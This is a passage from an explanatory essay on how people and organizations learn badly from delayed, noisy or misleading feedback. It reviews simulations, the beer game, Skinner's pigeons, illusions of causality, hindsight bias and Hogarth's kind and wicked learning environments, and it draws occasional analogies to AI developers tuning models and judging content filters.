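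When Denrell and colleagues credited the previous 30 steps after each success, the simulated organizations improved faster at first but then leveled off, and organizations that credited one step at a time eventually overtook them. The first successful route was mostly random wandering, and crediting so much of it turned the wandering into a routine. The researchers describe the result as mostly superstitious learning. They recommend this approach only for a learner who needs to find some way of reaching the goal quickly and can accept a bad one.

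Partial knowledge of the route to a goal can help or harm learners, depending on where it comes from. Denrell and colleagues found that even fragments of knowledge were very useful when the organization had worked them out from real successes. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, a later simulation with six switches, gave learners some correct hints at the start. After 99 practice rounds, learners with no hints needed about 6.6 steps to reach the goal, while learners with a single hint needed about 200, because they had learned to head for the hinted setting even when this took them away from the goal. Learners with hints did better than those without only when the hints covered at least 24 of the 63 settings other than the goal. But the model gave each hint the same value as the goal and never revised it. A learner that valued hints less, or revised their value, might have done better.

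### Why an algorithm can do this and a developer often can't

The update rule comes from reinforcement learning in computer science. Arthur Samuel used an early form of it in a checkers program in 1959, and Rahmandad's simulated organizations use a version of it too. The rule will eventually reach the correct values if the learner tries every action in every situation often enough. A checkers program can make many trials because it can play game after game without stopping.

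Training a neural network involves a further credit assignment problem, because it requires working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Backpropagation does this by starting from the error and moving backward through the network, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect that error. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an online essay, describes this as turning global feedback into local feedback.

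So the training algorithm has workable methods of assigning credit to actions and weights. The developer needs to assign credit to other things, such as a choice of training data, a reward signal or an edit to the system prompt. A developer releases a few models a year, changes many things between them, and rarely faces the same situation twice. By the rule above, a decision ten steps before the visible result would receive no credit until the tenth repetition. Developers can reason about causes instead, but then they depend on their reasoning being right.

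### What the simulations leave out

Unlike people, the learners in these models always know how good a result was and record their own actions perfectly. Denrell and colleagues acknowledge that the environment in their model never changes and contains no competitors. Rahmandad changed the payoffs halfway through some simulations, and the organizations then performed worse than before. Restoring their original willingness to experiment hardly helped, because they soon relied on their old estimates again.

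In other ways the learners are much worse off than people. A farmer can ask a neighbor why fields need rest, and an AI developer can retrain a small model with one thing changed. None of the simulated learners can go back to an earlier period and try it differently, so we can learn little from the models about how much a controlled experiment would help.

The results also depend on the payoff function. A long delay does much less harm when the best policy is to repeat a single action. With $K$ at 4, Rahmandad measured a performance gain of 90 percent in that case, but only about a third when good results required different actions at different times.

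*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports a similar effect in people. In an experiment with a simulated service firm, longer delays pushed participants toward strategies with quick returns, even when much better ones were available.

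## Experiments with people who manage delayed systems

The learners in those simulations followed rules that researchers had programmed. To find out what rules people follow, researchers put them in charge of a simulated business and record every decision. The best-known exercise of this kind is the Beer Distribution Game, a board game MIT developed to teach management students about economic dynamics. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) used records of the game to work out how players decide what to order and why they do so badly.

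### How to play the beer game

Four players share a board, and each runs one stage of a supply chain. Customers buy from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory, which brews the beer. Pennies stand for cases of beer. Orders and shipments both take time to move along the chain, so a player waits at least three weeks for a delivery, and longer if the supplier has run out.

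Each week a player fills the orders that have come in, writes down the remaining stock, and decides how many cases to order, which is the only decision in the game. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar a week. Everyone puts a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it. Teammates may not discuss the game. The retailer turns over a card each week to see how much customers want, while the other three see only the orders from the stage below them.

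At the start, every stage has 12 cases in stock, and 4 cases a week flow through the whole chain. The only outside change comes in week 5, when customer demand rises to 8 cases a week and stays there until the game ends at around week 36.

Sterman had records of 48 games, collected over four years. The players kept their own accounts, so he discarded the games with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players, a mix of MIT students and business executives. The discarded games tended to be slightly more extreme than those he kept. The table gives averages for these 11 games.

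| Stage | Largest weekly order | Week of largest order | Largest backlog (cases) | Largest stock (cases) | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | 25 | 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | 46 | 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | 45 | 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | 23 | 50 | $380 | $54 |

Customers raised their orders by 4 cases, but the factory's orders rose by 28 at their peak. This tendency for swings to grow from one stage to the next is called the bullwhip effect. Players first ran out of beer and then, when late deliveries arrived, had far more than they could sell. A full swing took about 21 weeks, although customers never changed their orders after week 5.

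The average team ran up costs of $2,028, against a benchmark of $204. Sterman got the benchmark by having a computer play all four positions with a simple ordering rule and searching for the settings that cost least. The rule used only information the players had, but he chose its settings knowing how this particular game would go, which no player could know. The tenfold gap therefore probably overstates what a careful beginner could have saved.

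### The ordering rule

Sterman proposed that players start from the number of cases they expect their customer to order, then adjust it to correct their stock:

$$O_t=\max\bigl(0,\; \hat L_t+\alpha\,(S'-S_t-\beta\,SL_t)\bigr)$$

Here $O_t$ is the order in week $t$, $\hat L_t$ is the expected demand, and $S_t$ is the stock minus any backlog. The supply line, $SL_t$, is the goods a player has ordered but not yet received. The player tries to make up a share $\alpha$ of any shortfall in one week, and takes a share $\beta$ of the supply line into account. The target, $S'$, is the desired stock plus, if the player counts the supply line, the beer that should be on its way.

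Suppose two shopkeepers have sold 4 cases a week for years, and sales now rise to 8. Both know the new figure, both want 12 cases in stock, and both try to make up any shortfall at once, so $\alpha$ is 1. Deliveries arrive three weeks after the order, so deliveries of 4 keep coming for the first three weeks. The first shopkeeper ignores the supply line and orders 8 cases plus the difference between 12 and her current stock. The second wants another 16 cases on the way each time he orders, so he orders 8 plus the difference between 28 and the total he has in stock and on the way.

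| Week | First shopkeeper's stock | Her order | Second shopkeeper's stock | His order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The first shopkeeper orders the same missing cases again every week because they haven't reached her shelf yet. In week 5 her stock is exactly right, but she has 44 cases on order and will sell only 24 in the three weeks it takes them to arrive. She then orders nothing for four weeks, and by week 12 her shelf is empty again. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

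Most players behaved more like the first shopkeeper. When Sterman fitted the rule to each player's orders, the average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only five players took more than two-thirds of the supply line into account. The factory player on a team called Grizzly ignored the supply line and tried to make up 65 percent of any shortfall each week. The distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, and the factory's from 4 to 50. The factory later had 69 cases in stock, while the distributor wanted about 5 a week. On another team, Suds, the distributor's orders reached 50, but the factory player counted the whole supply line and ordered less erratically than the distributor.

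The rule accounted for 71 percent of the variation in an average player's orders, which is a good fit but doesn't prove that players think this way. Sterman also replayed the games on a computer, replacing each player with the rule fitted to that player's orders, and costs fell by only about 5 percent. So the high costs came mostly from the rule, rather than from orders that jumped about from week to week.

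### Blaming the customers

After each game, Sterman asked the players to draw the pattern of customer demand. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell to between 0 and 12. Only a few drew a nearly flat line. When the players saw the real figures, many were shocked, and some refused to believe them. Hardly anyone suggested that the players' own decisions had caused the swings.

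Many players concluded that they would do better with better forecasts of demand. Sterman grants that forecasts would probably help somewhat, but the first shopkeeper had a perfect forecast and still overstocked her shop with beer. He calls such errors misperceptions of feedback. People lose track of actions they have taken that have not yet had an effect, and when the effect arrives, they attribute it to outside events. The players' lesson is superstitious, since studying customers in the next game would not correct the real fault.

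The factory players' incoming orders did rise and fall, because the distributor was making the same mistake, and the rules stopped the players from seeing what customers wanted. It was therefore reasonable for them to guess that customer demand was rising and falling. One could argue that the game measures how well its rules hide information and shows little about how people reason.

Two other experiments count against this. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) reports a version in which every player knew how likely each level of customer demand was. The experiment also removed the usual operational causes of the bullwhip effect, but the effect still appeared. In an earlier experiment that Sterman describes, each participant managed investment in a simulated economy alone, with perfect information and no time limit. Participants still produced large cycles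 and underestimated the lag between action and response. The same kind of ordering rule accounted for 85 percent of the variation in their decisions.

### Whether practice helps

Another objection is that people do badly because the task is new to them. In many experiments, participants got only one attempt. In others, such as the psychologist Berndt Brehmer's work with simulated forest fires, they had little or no relevant training. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, tried to remove both problems. They recruited 122 people from a corporate strategy course at MIT, most of them management students with several years of business experience. Each participant had to launch a new product five times. A launch lasted ten simulated years, and every quarter the participant set a price and a target for production capacity, which took about a year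 on average to build.

Sales of such a product grow quickly because recent buyers tell other people about it. Eventually most potential customers own one, and sales fall to replacements for worn-out units. A firm that built enough capacity for the peak then has more than it needs. Participants could make both the boom and the decline steeper, because low prices and fast expansion brought in buyers sooner. Paich and Sterman varied the strength of this feedback by changing how much each recent buyer influenced others and how long the product lasted.

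One participant's log of a first attempt illustrates the experience. He set out to grow at the pace of the market, but orders soon exceeded his capacity. He raised his target to 500,000 units a quarter and vowed never to add more, then raised it to 1 million and later to 1.5 million, making the same vow each time. His final target was 5 million. Orders peaked in quarter 12, but his capacity didn't peak until quarter 18, just as orders hit their low point. He wrote "Fire the CEO" after losing $475 million by quarter 21.

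Participants earned on average less than 24 percent as much as a simple rule that assumed demand would keep growing at its latest rate, aimed for half the market, and set prices at cost plus 25 percent. The rule did not account for market saturation, yet it outperformed participants in 87 percent of the launches. It had some benefit of hindsight, because the researchers chose two of its settings to maximize earnings across the five markets. In the market with the strongest feedback, participants lost $121 million on average, while the rule made $229 million. In the market with the weakest feedback, participants made $605 million on average and the rule made $922 million.

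With practice, average earnings rose from 13 percent of the rule's profit in the first launch to 63 percent in the fifth, though most of the improvement had come by the fourth. But Paich and Sterman found that participants came to pay less attention to current demand and rely more on their memory of how big the market had been before. By the last launch, many quickly built the capacity they expected to need in the long run and changed it little afterward. This worked because the number of potential customers was the same every time. It would not work for a firm whose next product has a market a tenth the size. Participants also showed no sign of catching up in the markets with strong feedback, as they should have if they had come to understand what causes a boom and a bust.

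Poor displays probably don't explain these results. Participants could see 19 variables on their screens, graph the history of any of them, and take as long as they liked. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) compared two ways of presenting results in a similar task. Its participants' notes on their reasons showed that they knew what made the task complex, but they couldn't deal with that complexity effectively under either format.

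### Whether a longer delay makes things worse

Paich and Sterman kept the delay in building capacity constant, so their experiment can't show the effect of a longer delay. Two smaller studies that varied the delay found opposite results.

In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), nine MIT students managed an inventory in which their production could also raise or lower sales, either immediately or after two or four periods. Diehl scored them by dividing the lowest possible cost by their actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. They averaged 0.70 when production had no effect on sales and just under 0.5 when the effect was strongest in either direction. The delay made hardly any difference, as they averaged 0.55 with no delay and 0.53 with a four-period delay.

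Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, asked 24 engineering students to bring a stock of T-shirts to a target level in a game. Eight played with delays of 2 to 11 days, eight with stronger or weaker feedback, and eight with production that responded unevenly to their decisions. Only the delay made performance worse than in a simple version of the game, and longer delays did more harm. Even perfect play is less accurate with a delay, but Özgün and Barlas allowed for this, so the extra errors came from the players.

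Two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Diehl told his participants how long the delay was, while the T-shirt players knew only that there was one. This fits the simulations described earlier, where learners did well only if they judged the delay correctly. The T-shirt players also had to wait for their decisions to change production, whereas in Diehl's game only a side effect of production was delayed. With eight or nine people in each study, though, chance could explain much of the conflict. Diehl and Sterman returned to the subject in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), which Özgün and Barlas list among the studies in which the strength of feedback affected performance.

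Özgün and Barlas also found that students in all three groups improved with practice. When they went back to the simple game, two of the groups did better than before, but the students who had practiced with delays did not. Practicing with a delay may teach people habits that suit only that delay.

### Experienced managers

The beer game has one sensible way to play, but a real firm often has several workable strategies, some of which produce results sooner than others. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, the service-firm experiment mentioned earlier, tested this kind of choice with 249 people recruited online. They set employees' pay and the structure of the work over four practice rounds of 24 simulated quarters each, then chose a final strategy. They could keep labor costs down with simple, standardized jobs, which raised profits quickly, or pay employees well and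 build their skills, which cost more at first but was 50 percent more profitable in the end.

Longer delays pushed participants toward the cheap-labor strategy and lowered their earnings. Random noise in the results also lowered earnings, but only when delays were short, and by a little under half as much as delay did. These are average effects, and participants varied widely. According to *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, delay, noise and participants' personal characteristics together accounted for only 7 percent of the differences in performance.

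Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, used a simulated service firm in two experiments whose participants included experienced managers. Delays pushed both the managers and the other participants toward quick returns. Delays and uncertainty also made participants more likely to stick with the strategy they initially believed in. Because the managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, they did worse than the general participants when the firm didn't work as they expected.

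Experience can still be useful. A manager whose beliefs happen to fit the firm might well gain from holding on to them while the results are unclear, and would avoid a long search. But slow, noisy results make it hard for a manager to find out whether the beliefs fit. Rahmandad and Gary add that delays may lead decision-makers with similar beliefs to settle on similar strategies. An outside observer could easily take that agreement as evidence that the strategy was the best one.

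### From the game to the firm

The advantage of a laboratory game is that the researcher knows the right answer. Sterman could say that the players' explanation was false because he knew what customer orders were on the prepared deck of cards. A consultant who visits a real brewery after a bad year can't dismiss the same explanation, since demand may really have swung.

It is harder to say how much these errors explain what happens in real firms. Sterman cites American industrial output between 1947 and 1987, when production of materials varied around its long-term trend by about 10 percent and production of consumer goods by about 6 percent. The beer game would lead us to expect this pattern. But prices, interest rates and the habit of postponing big purchases in a recession could also produce it, and we can't separate these causes using the figures.

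Sterman also finds it implausible that a manager would simply forget about goods on order, as the Grizzly player seems to have done. He suggests that the problem in real markets is that the supply line is spread over many competitors. Each property developer knows about its own unfinished office building but not how many others are going up.

Teams inside an AI company could have the same difficulty. Suppose users complain in March that a model refuses harmless requests, and one team changes the training data for the next model, due in June. Complaints continue in April because users still have the old model, so a second team, unaware of the first change, adjusts the reward signal. The June model would contain both corrections and might now accept requests it should refuse. An accurate count of complaints would not prevent this, but a shared list of unreleased changes might. The teams would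 still have to estimate how large an effect each change will have.

The games are harder than real management in some respects and easier in others. A beer game takes about 90 minutes, and its rules forbid the obvious remedy of phoning the supplier. Real firms also have planning software and specialists who only manage stock. But Paich and Sterman argue that their participants had better conditions for learning than managers usually do. Their results were immediate and accurate, they couldn't go bankrupt, and they played through up to fifty simulated years of an industry, while a real manager may change jobs before seeing the full results of a single decision. Paich and Sterman also cite studies in which markets with long lags and strong feedback, such as commercial property and shipping, are less stable than services. However, those industries also buy much larger and longer-lasting assets,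 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of managers' misunderstandings.

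## Experiments on seeing causes where there are none

Players of the beer game misread their results, but their orders did affect those results. Psychologists have also put animals and people in situations where nothing they do affects the outcome, so any belief that their actions matter is false.

### Skinner's pigeons

*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Skinner kept pigeons hungry, at 75 percent of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting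 its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar.

Skinner's explanation was that food made the bird more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived. The bird was then more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding, which strengthened the habit further. Feeding every minute was much less effective at creating habits than feeding every 15 seconds, partly because the bird did many other things in between that brought no food. Once formed, though, a habit could last after the feeding stopped. One bird that had started hopping from side to side made more than 10,000 hops without food before it largely stopped.

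Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but recorded behavior in much more detail, with an observer pressing buttons to log what each bird did, second by second. Four pigeons received food regardless of their behavior, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds. What the birds did just after eating varied from bird to bird, and included turning in circles and flapping their wings. As the next feeding approached, all four settled into pecking at the wall that held the feeder and kept at it until the food came.

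In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than on any other activity, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. If coincidence with food were enough to strengthen a behavior, as Skinner argued, the habit should have grown stronger. Instead it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked before.

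Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that food makes pigeons peck, so a pigeon that has learned when food is due starts pecking before it arrives, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated before they were fed. They conceded that this doesn't explain every case. One of their own birds kept its head in the feeder until they changed the feeding schedule, and researchers in other laboratories had seen habits other than pecking persist for a long time.

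Timberlake and Lucas (1985) tested both explanations and preferred a third, that the birds were looking for food in the way their species normally does. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022), a review of this research, reports that nearly all of the pigeons in that study turned away from the hopper after eating and came back partway through the interval, much as pigeons circle when they search a field for seeds. In one test, Timberlake and Lucas withheld the food if a bird was near the hopper in the last three seconds. The birds still tended to go there, even though they lost the food by doing so. In another study, chickens on similar schedules mostly scratched and pecked at the floor.

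Skinner stood by his account. In *Upon Further Reflection*, a later book, he wrote that he was "quite sure of my original observation" and had repeated it many times, often in lectures. Repeating it can't settle the dispute, because his critics agree that hungry pigeons fed on a timer behave oddly but disagree with him about why. The test in which birds lost their food by going to the hopper is better evidence, because a habit built only by coincidence with food should have died out.

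People seem to pick up rituals from coincidence less readily than Skinner's account suggests. In *Superstitious behavior in humans*, Ono (1987) sat 20 students in front of three large levers and a counter that gained a point every 30 or 60 seconds, at fixed or varying intervals, whatever they did. The students were not told to do anything in particular, and three of them developed persistent superstitions. Ingvarsson and Fernandez add that people can invent a rule to explain a few coincidences and then follow it, so even these three students may not have learned in the way Skinner thought his pigeons did.

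### Measuring the difference an action makes

Most later experiments ask people what they believe, instead of watching for rituals. The researcher then needs a correct answer to compare their beliefs with. The usual one is the contingency, the probability of the outcome given the action minus its probability without the action:

$$\Delta p = P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{action}) - P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{no action})$$

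Suppose a company has a filter meant to prevent security incidents on its website. The filter is on for 80 of 100 weeks and off for the other 20.

| | Quiet weeks | Weeks with an incident | Share quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Filter off | 16 | 4 | 80% |

The contingency is $64/80 - 16/20 = 0$, so these records are no evidence that the filter prevents anything. The staff, however, can remember 64 weeks in which the filter was on and nothing went wrong, more than all the other weeks combined. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) report in *Illusions of causality*, a review of their own group's experiments, that people give special weight to cases in which the supposed cause and the outcome occur together. Few people would remember a week when the filter was off and nothing went wrong.

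The filter may work even if the contingency is zero. If the staff switched it on whenever they expected trouble, it may have made dangerous weeks as quiet as safe ones. Choosing the weeks at random would rule out this explanation.

### Frequent outcomes and frequent action

In a typical experiment that Matute and colleagues review, participants play doctors and see the records of 40 or 50 fictitious patients, one at a time. Some patients take a drug and some recover, but recovery is equally likely with or without it. Participants then rate the drug from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective). The correct rating is 0, but people often give a much higher one. Matute and colleagues call this the illusion of causality, or the illusion of control when the supposed cause is the participant's own action.

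The illusion is stronger when the outcome is frequent. A useless drug looks better if 75 percent of patients recover than if 25 percent do. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* describes the classic demonstration, Alloy and Abramson's experiment with a button that had no effect on a green light. Participants thought the button had more control over the light when it came on often. The size of the effect varies widely. In two experiments in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, how often a light bulb lit up explained 14 percent and 49 percent of the variation in people's ratings of their own control (measured by partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size). In the first experiment, people who felt more in control also persisted longer once the rewards began to shrink.

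*Causal illusions in the classroom* cites a study by Willett and Rottman that found the same illusion when participants saw one case a day for 24 days. Managers also rarely see many cases in quick succession.

Frequent action has a similar effect. Matute and colleagues report that, all else equal, a useless drug seems more effective if 75 percent of patients take it than if 25 percent do, and that the illusion is strongest when both the drug and recovery are common. The illusion can reinforce itself, since people use a treatment more when they think it works, which makes it seem even more effective. In one experiment they describe, participants prescribed a useless drug that always caused side effects in one group's patients and never in the other's. Those who saw no side effects prescribed the drug more often and overestimated its effectiveness more.

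Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, changed how often people acted by telling some that their budget for the drug was tight and others that it was ample. Both groups could actually afford to treat all 30 patients, and 70 percent recovered with or without the drug. Participants with the tight budget treated fewer patients in all three experiments, each with about 200 people. They also rated the drug lower in two of the three, where the budget accounted for 3.5 and 10.9 percent of the variation in ratings. In the third, the difference in ratings could have been due to chance.

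Personal stake seems to matter less than one would guess. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants decided whom to treat while others watched an identical sequence of cases. The watchers had no decisions of their own to defend, yet they were about as wrong as the participants who chose.

### Whether it helps to hold back

If acting often strengthens the illusion, acting less often should weaken it. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants tried to make a flash appear by pressing a key that had no influence on it. The researchers told one group to respond on half the trials and the other to respond often. The first group responded 48 percent of the time and rated its control at 26 out of 100 on average, while the second responded 65 percent of the time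 and gave an average rating of 31. The difference in ratings is about as large as its standard error, so the averages alone are weak evidence that the instruction to respond less weakened the illusion. Even the group that responded less gave an average rating well above the correct answer of 0.

In their third experiment, Vinas and colleagues warned some participants about the illusion and advised them to compare recovery with and without the drug, but didn't tell them how often to withhold it. These participants treated fewer patients and gave the drug lower ratings. The advice accounted for 3.7 percent of the variation in ratings, and its effect was clear only among those with an ample budget. The advised participants were also given a new goal, to find out whether the drug worked rather than to heal as many patients as possible, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice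 from that of the goal.

In the first two experiments, Vinas and colleagues offered some participants up to £2 for an accurate answer, on top of a £1 fee, but found no sign that the bonus improved their judgments. They suggest that participants already believed they were judging the drug in the right way. If so, rewarding a company's staff for finding the true cause of a failure may make their explanations more confident but no better.

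These experiments may overstate the problem. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* criticizes the kind of scale they use. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who thinks the drug does nothing but answers a little carelessly can only err upward. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are lower on scales that also allow negative answers. This casts more doubt on the size of the illusion than on the comparisons between groups, since the groups used the same scale.

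Another objection is that participants may be responding to real patterns in what they saw. A doctor who sees 15 of 20 treated patients and 6 of 10 untreated patients recover has observed a contingency of 0.15, even if the true contingency is 0. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people's claims of control tracked such chance correlations, and its simulations produced illusions of control from this sensitivity alone. Vinas and colleagues reply that these deviations are usually small and random, so they can't fully explain a consistent error in one direction.

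People are fairly good at detecting relationships that exist but have more trouble recognizing when there is none, according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*. Matute and colleagues simulated a simple learning algorithm that also errs at first when there is no relationship. Its estimate approaches the correct value of zero after enough cases, but most slowly when both the supposed cause and the outcome are common.

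### Judging a decision after the result is known

The participants in these experiments saw the action before the outcome. People who investigate a failure start from the outcome and work backward, which introduces other errors.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four results had been. Participants who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 percent. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as more predictable once one knows it. Being told a result also changed which facts in the description people considered relevant, even when the result was false. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and they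 still overestimated what they would have known. Chen and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2021 with nearly 900 participants and found the bias again.

An inquiry into a failed product launch could go wrong in the same way. Its members might read two years of email and see the one message that mentioned the eventual fault as an obvious warning, without noticing the forty others that warned of faults that never appeared. A forecast written before the launch would help by showing what people expected at the time.

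In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a related error, outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out even when one knows everything the decision-maker knew. In one of their cases, a physician recommends an operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add years to his life, but that kills 8 percent of patients. Students rated the physician's thinking as better when the man lived than when he died. Students whom Baron and Hershey asked agreed that the result shouldn't count, but it affected their ratings anyway. Aiyer and colleagues found the same bias in a 2023 replication with almost 700 people. The bias matters for learning because an organization that punishes sound decisions that turn out badly, and rewards careless ones that turn out well, will gradually get more careless decisions.

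### Rare failures and a safeguard that is always on

Suppose that the company never turns its filter off and has an incident in only one week out of a hundred. The outcome it wants, a quiet week, occurs 99 percent of the time and the supposed cause is always present, so both conditions that strengthen the illusion are close to their maximum. The contingency cannot be calculated, because the second probability requires weeks without the filter and there are none. Two years of experience would look much the same whether the filter prevented many incidents or none.

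An experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe, comes close to this situation. Some participants had to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, although nothing they did affected it. The group for whom the word never appeared was more confident than the others that they had found a method that worked. Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that this finding concerns what people said, not what they did.

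Turning the filter off for a while would help much less than it did in the 100-week example, because a short clean record is weak evidence here, as it was for the nuclear plant. If the filter does nothing, the chance of going twenty weeks without an incident after turning it off is about 82 percent. If it has been preventing half of all incidents, the true risk without it is 2 percent a week, and the chance is still about 67 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this small by the usual statistical standard, the company would need roughly 2,300 weeks with the filter and 2,300 without, or about 44 years of each.

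An AI developer that checks every reply with a content filter can count conversations instead of weeks, so for a common and fairly harmless fault it could collect enough cases much sooner. For a rare and dangerous fault, the developer may be unwilling to switch the filter off for anyone. It then has to learn mainly from the occasional failure that gets through, and the people who investigate that failure will already know how it ended. Such a failure shows that the filter can miss something, but not how much it normally stops.

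## Studies of when expert intuition can be trusted

Most participants in the experiments on false causes were judging something new to them, whereas physicians and hiring managers make the same kind of judgment for decades. The psychologist Robin Hogarth argued in *Educating Intuition* (2001) that whether this experience corrects their mistakes depends on the feedback they get.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the example of a physician at a New York hospital in the early 20th century who had a reputation for recognizing typhoid fever in its early stages. He thought he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues before announcing who would develop it. He was always right, because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting the patients himself.

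The physician had plenty of feedback, and all of it confirmed his method, so more years on the ward would only have made him more confident. Hogarth called this a wicked learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the right action or judgment. *Is teaching a wicked game*, a blog post about education, quotes Hogarth's comparison with a weather forecaster, whose forecast doesn't affect the weather. A physician acts on a diagnosis, and that action changes the patient and therefore the feedback.

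### Learning in one setting and judging in another

Hogarth and his co-authors later made the distinction more precise by comparing the learning set, $L$, which is what a person has experienced, with the target set, $T$, which is what the person now has to judge. They illustrated the possible relations between the two with the example of a manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants.

| Relation | In the hiring example | Environment |
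|---|---|---|
| $L$ and $T$ match | The test predicts performance perfectly | Kind |
| $L$ and $T$ match approximately | The test predicts performance with some random error | Kind |
| $L$ is only part of $T$ | The firm never hired low scorers, so nobody knows how they would perform | Wicked |
| $T$ is only part of $L$ | The best applicants have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed | Wicked |
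| $L$ and $T$ partly overlap | Past hires had excellent mentors, who raised their performance | Wicked |
| $L$ and $T$ have nothing in common | The manager judges by appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

Prediction can still be difficult in a kind environment. If the random errors are large, the manager may predict performance less accurately than in some wicked environments. But more experience would help with random errors, because a few lucky hires matter less after fifty more. Even after five hundred more, the manager would still learn nothing about the people the firm turned away.

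Hogarth and colleagues argue that people usually assume that $L$ and $T$ match. Even someone who suspects a mismatch may not know how to correct for it, because there is no record of what the missing cases would have shown. Like the manager whose hires had mentors, the typhoid physician helped produce the result he was predicting.

This way of classifying tasks also helps to show whether errors come from the judge or the environment. In a 2011 study, Hogarth and Soyer took probability problems that people typically get wrong and let participants watch simulated outcomes one after another. The participants' judgments were then quite accurate, so their reasoning had not been entirely at fault. But building such a simulation requires someone who already understands the process, and nobody on the typhoid ward had that understanding.

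### How a poor judge can look accurate

Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, asked why people are so confident in judgments that research had shown to be poor. In their model, good results can come from several things besides good judgment. Their later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), lists the main ones as the base rate (how many candidates would succeed anyway), the share of candidates selected, and the effect of how the selected candidates are then treated.

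Suppose a manager interviews 100 applicants and hires 20. Her interviews don't predict job performance, so her choices are no better than random. Half of the applicants would do the job well without help. The firm gives each new hire a mentor, and mentoring enables three in five of those who would otherwise do badly to do the job well.

| | Do well without help | Do well only with a mentor | Do badly either way | Total |
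|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Rejected | 40 | 24 | 16 | 80 |

The manager sees 16 of her 20 hires do well, a success rate of 80 percent. If the firm had hired and mentored the 80 people she rejected, 64 of them would have done well, which is also 80 percent. She never sees the second row. With worthless interviews, her success rate is

$$b+(1-b)\,m$$

where $b$ is the base rate and $m$ is the share of the others whom mentoring rescues. Nothing in this formula depends on her. Even if she chose slightly worse than chance, so that only 8 of her 20 hires would have done well unaided, mentoring would rescue about 7 of the other 12 and she would still see 15 successes.

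If an interview has some small value, results depend on the share of applicants hired. A firm that hires only the top 5 of 100 will see better results than a firm that hires the top 50 using the same interview. According to the 1981 review, people tend to remember outcomes as counts, so the manager may think of her 16 good hires without comparing them with anything.

She could test her judgment by hiring some of the applicants she would normally reject and giving them the same mentors. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter with a similar choice. He believes he can tell who will tip well, so he gives those customers better service and gets better tips from them. To find out whether he is right, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well. If his judgment is good, the experiment would cost him money. If he never tries it, the tips will keep confirming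 his predictions whether or not he has any skill.

### Two camps and their common ground

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) compares the views of two researchers who expected to disagree. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying successful experts, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his demonstrating errors in judgment.

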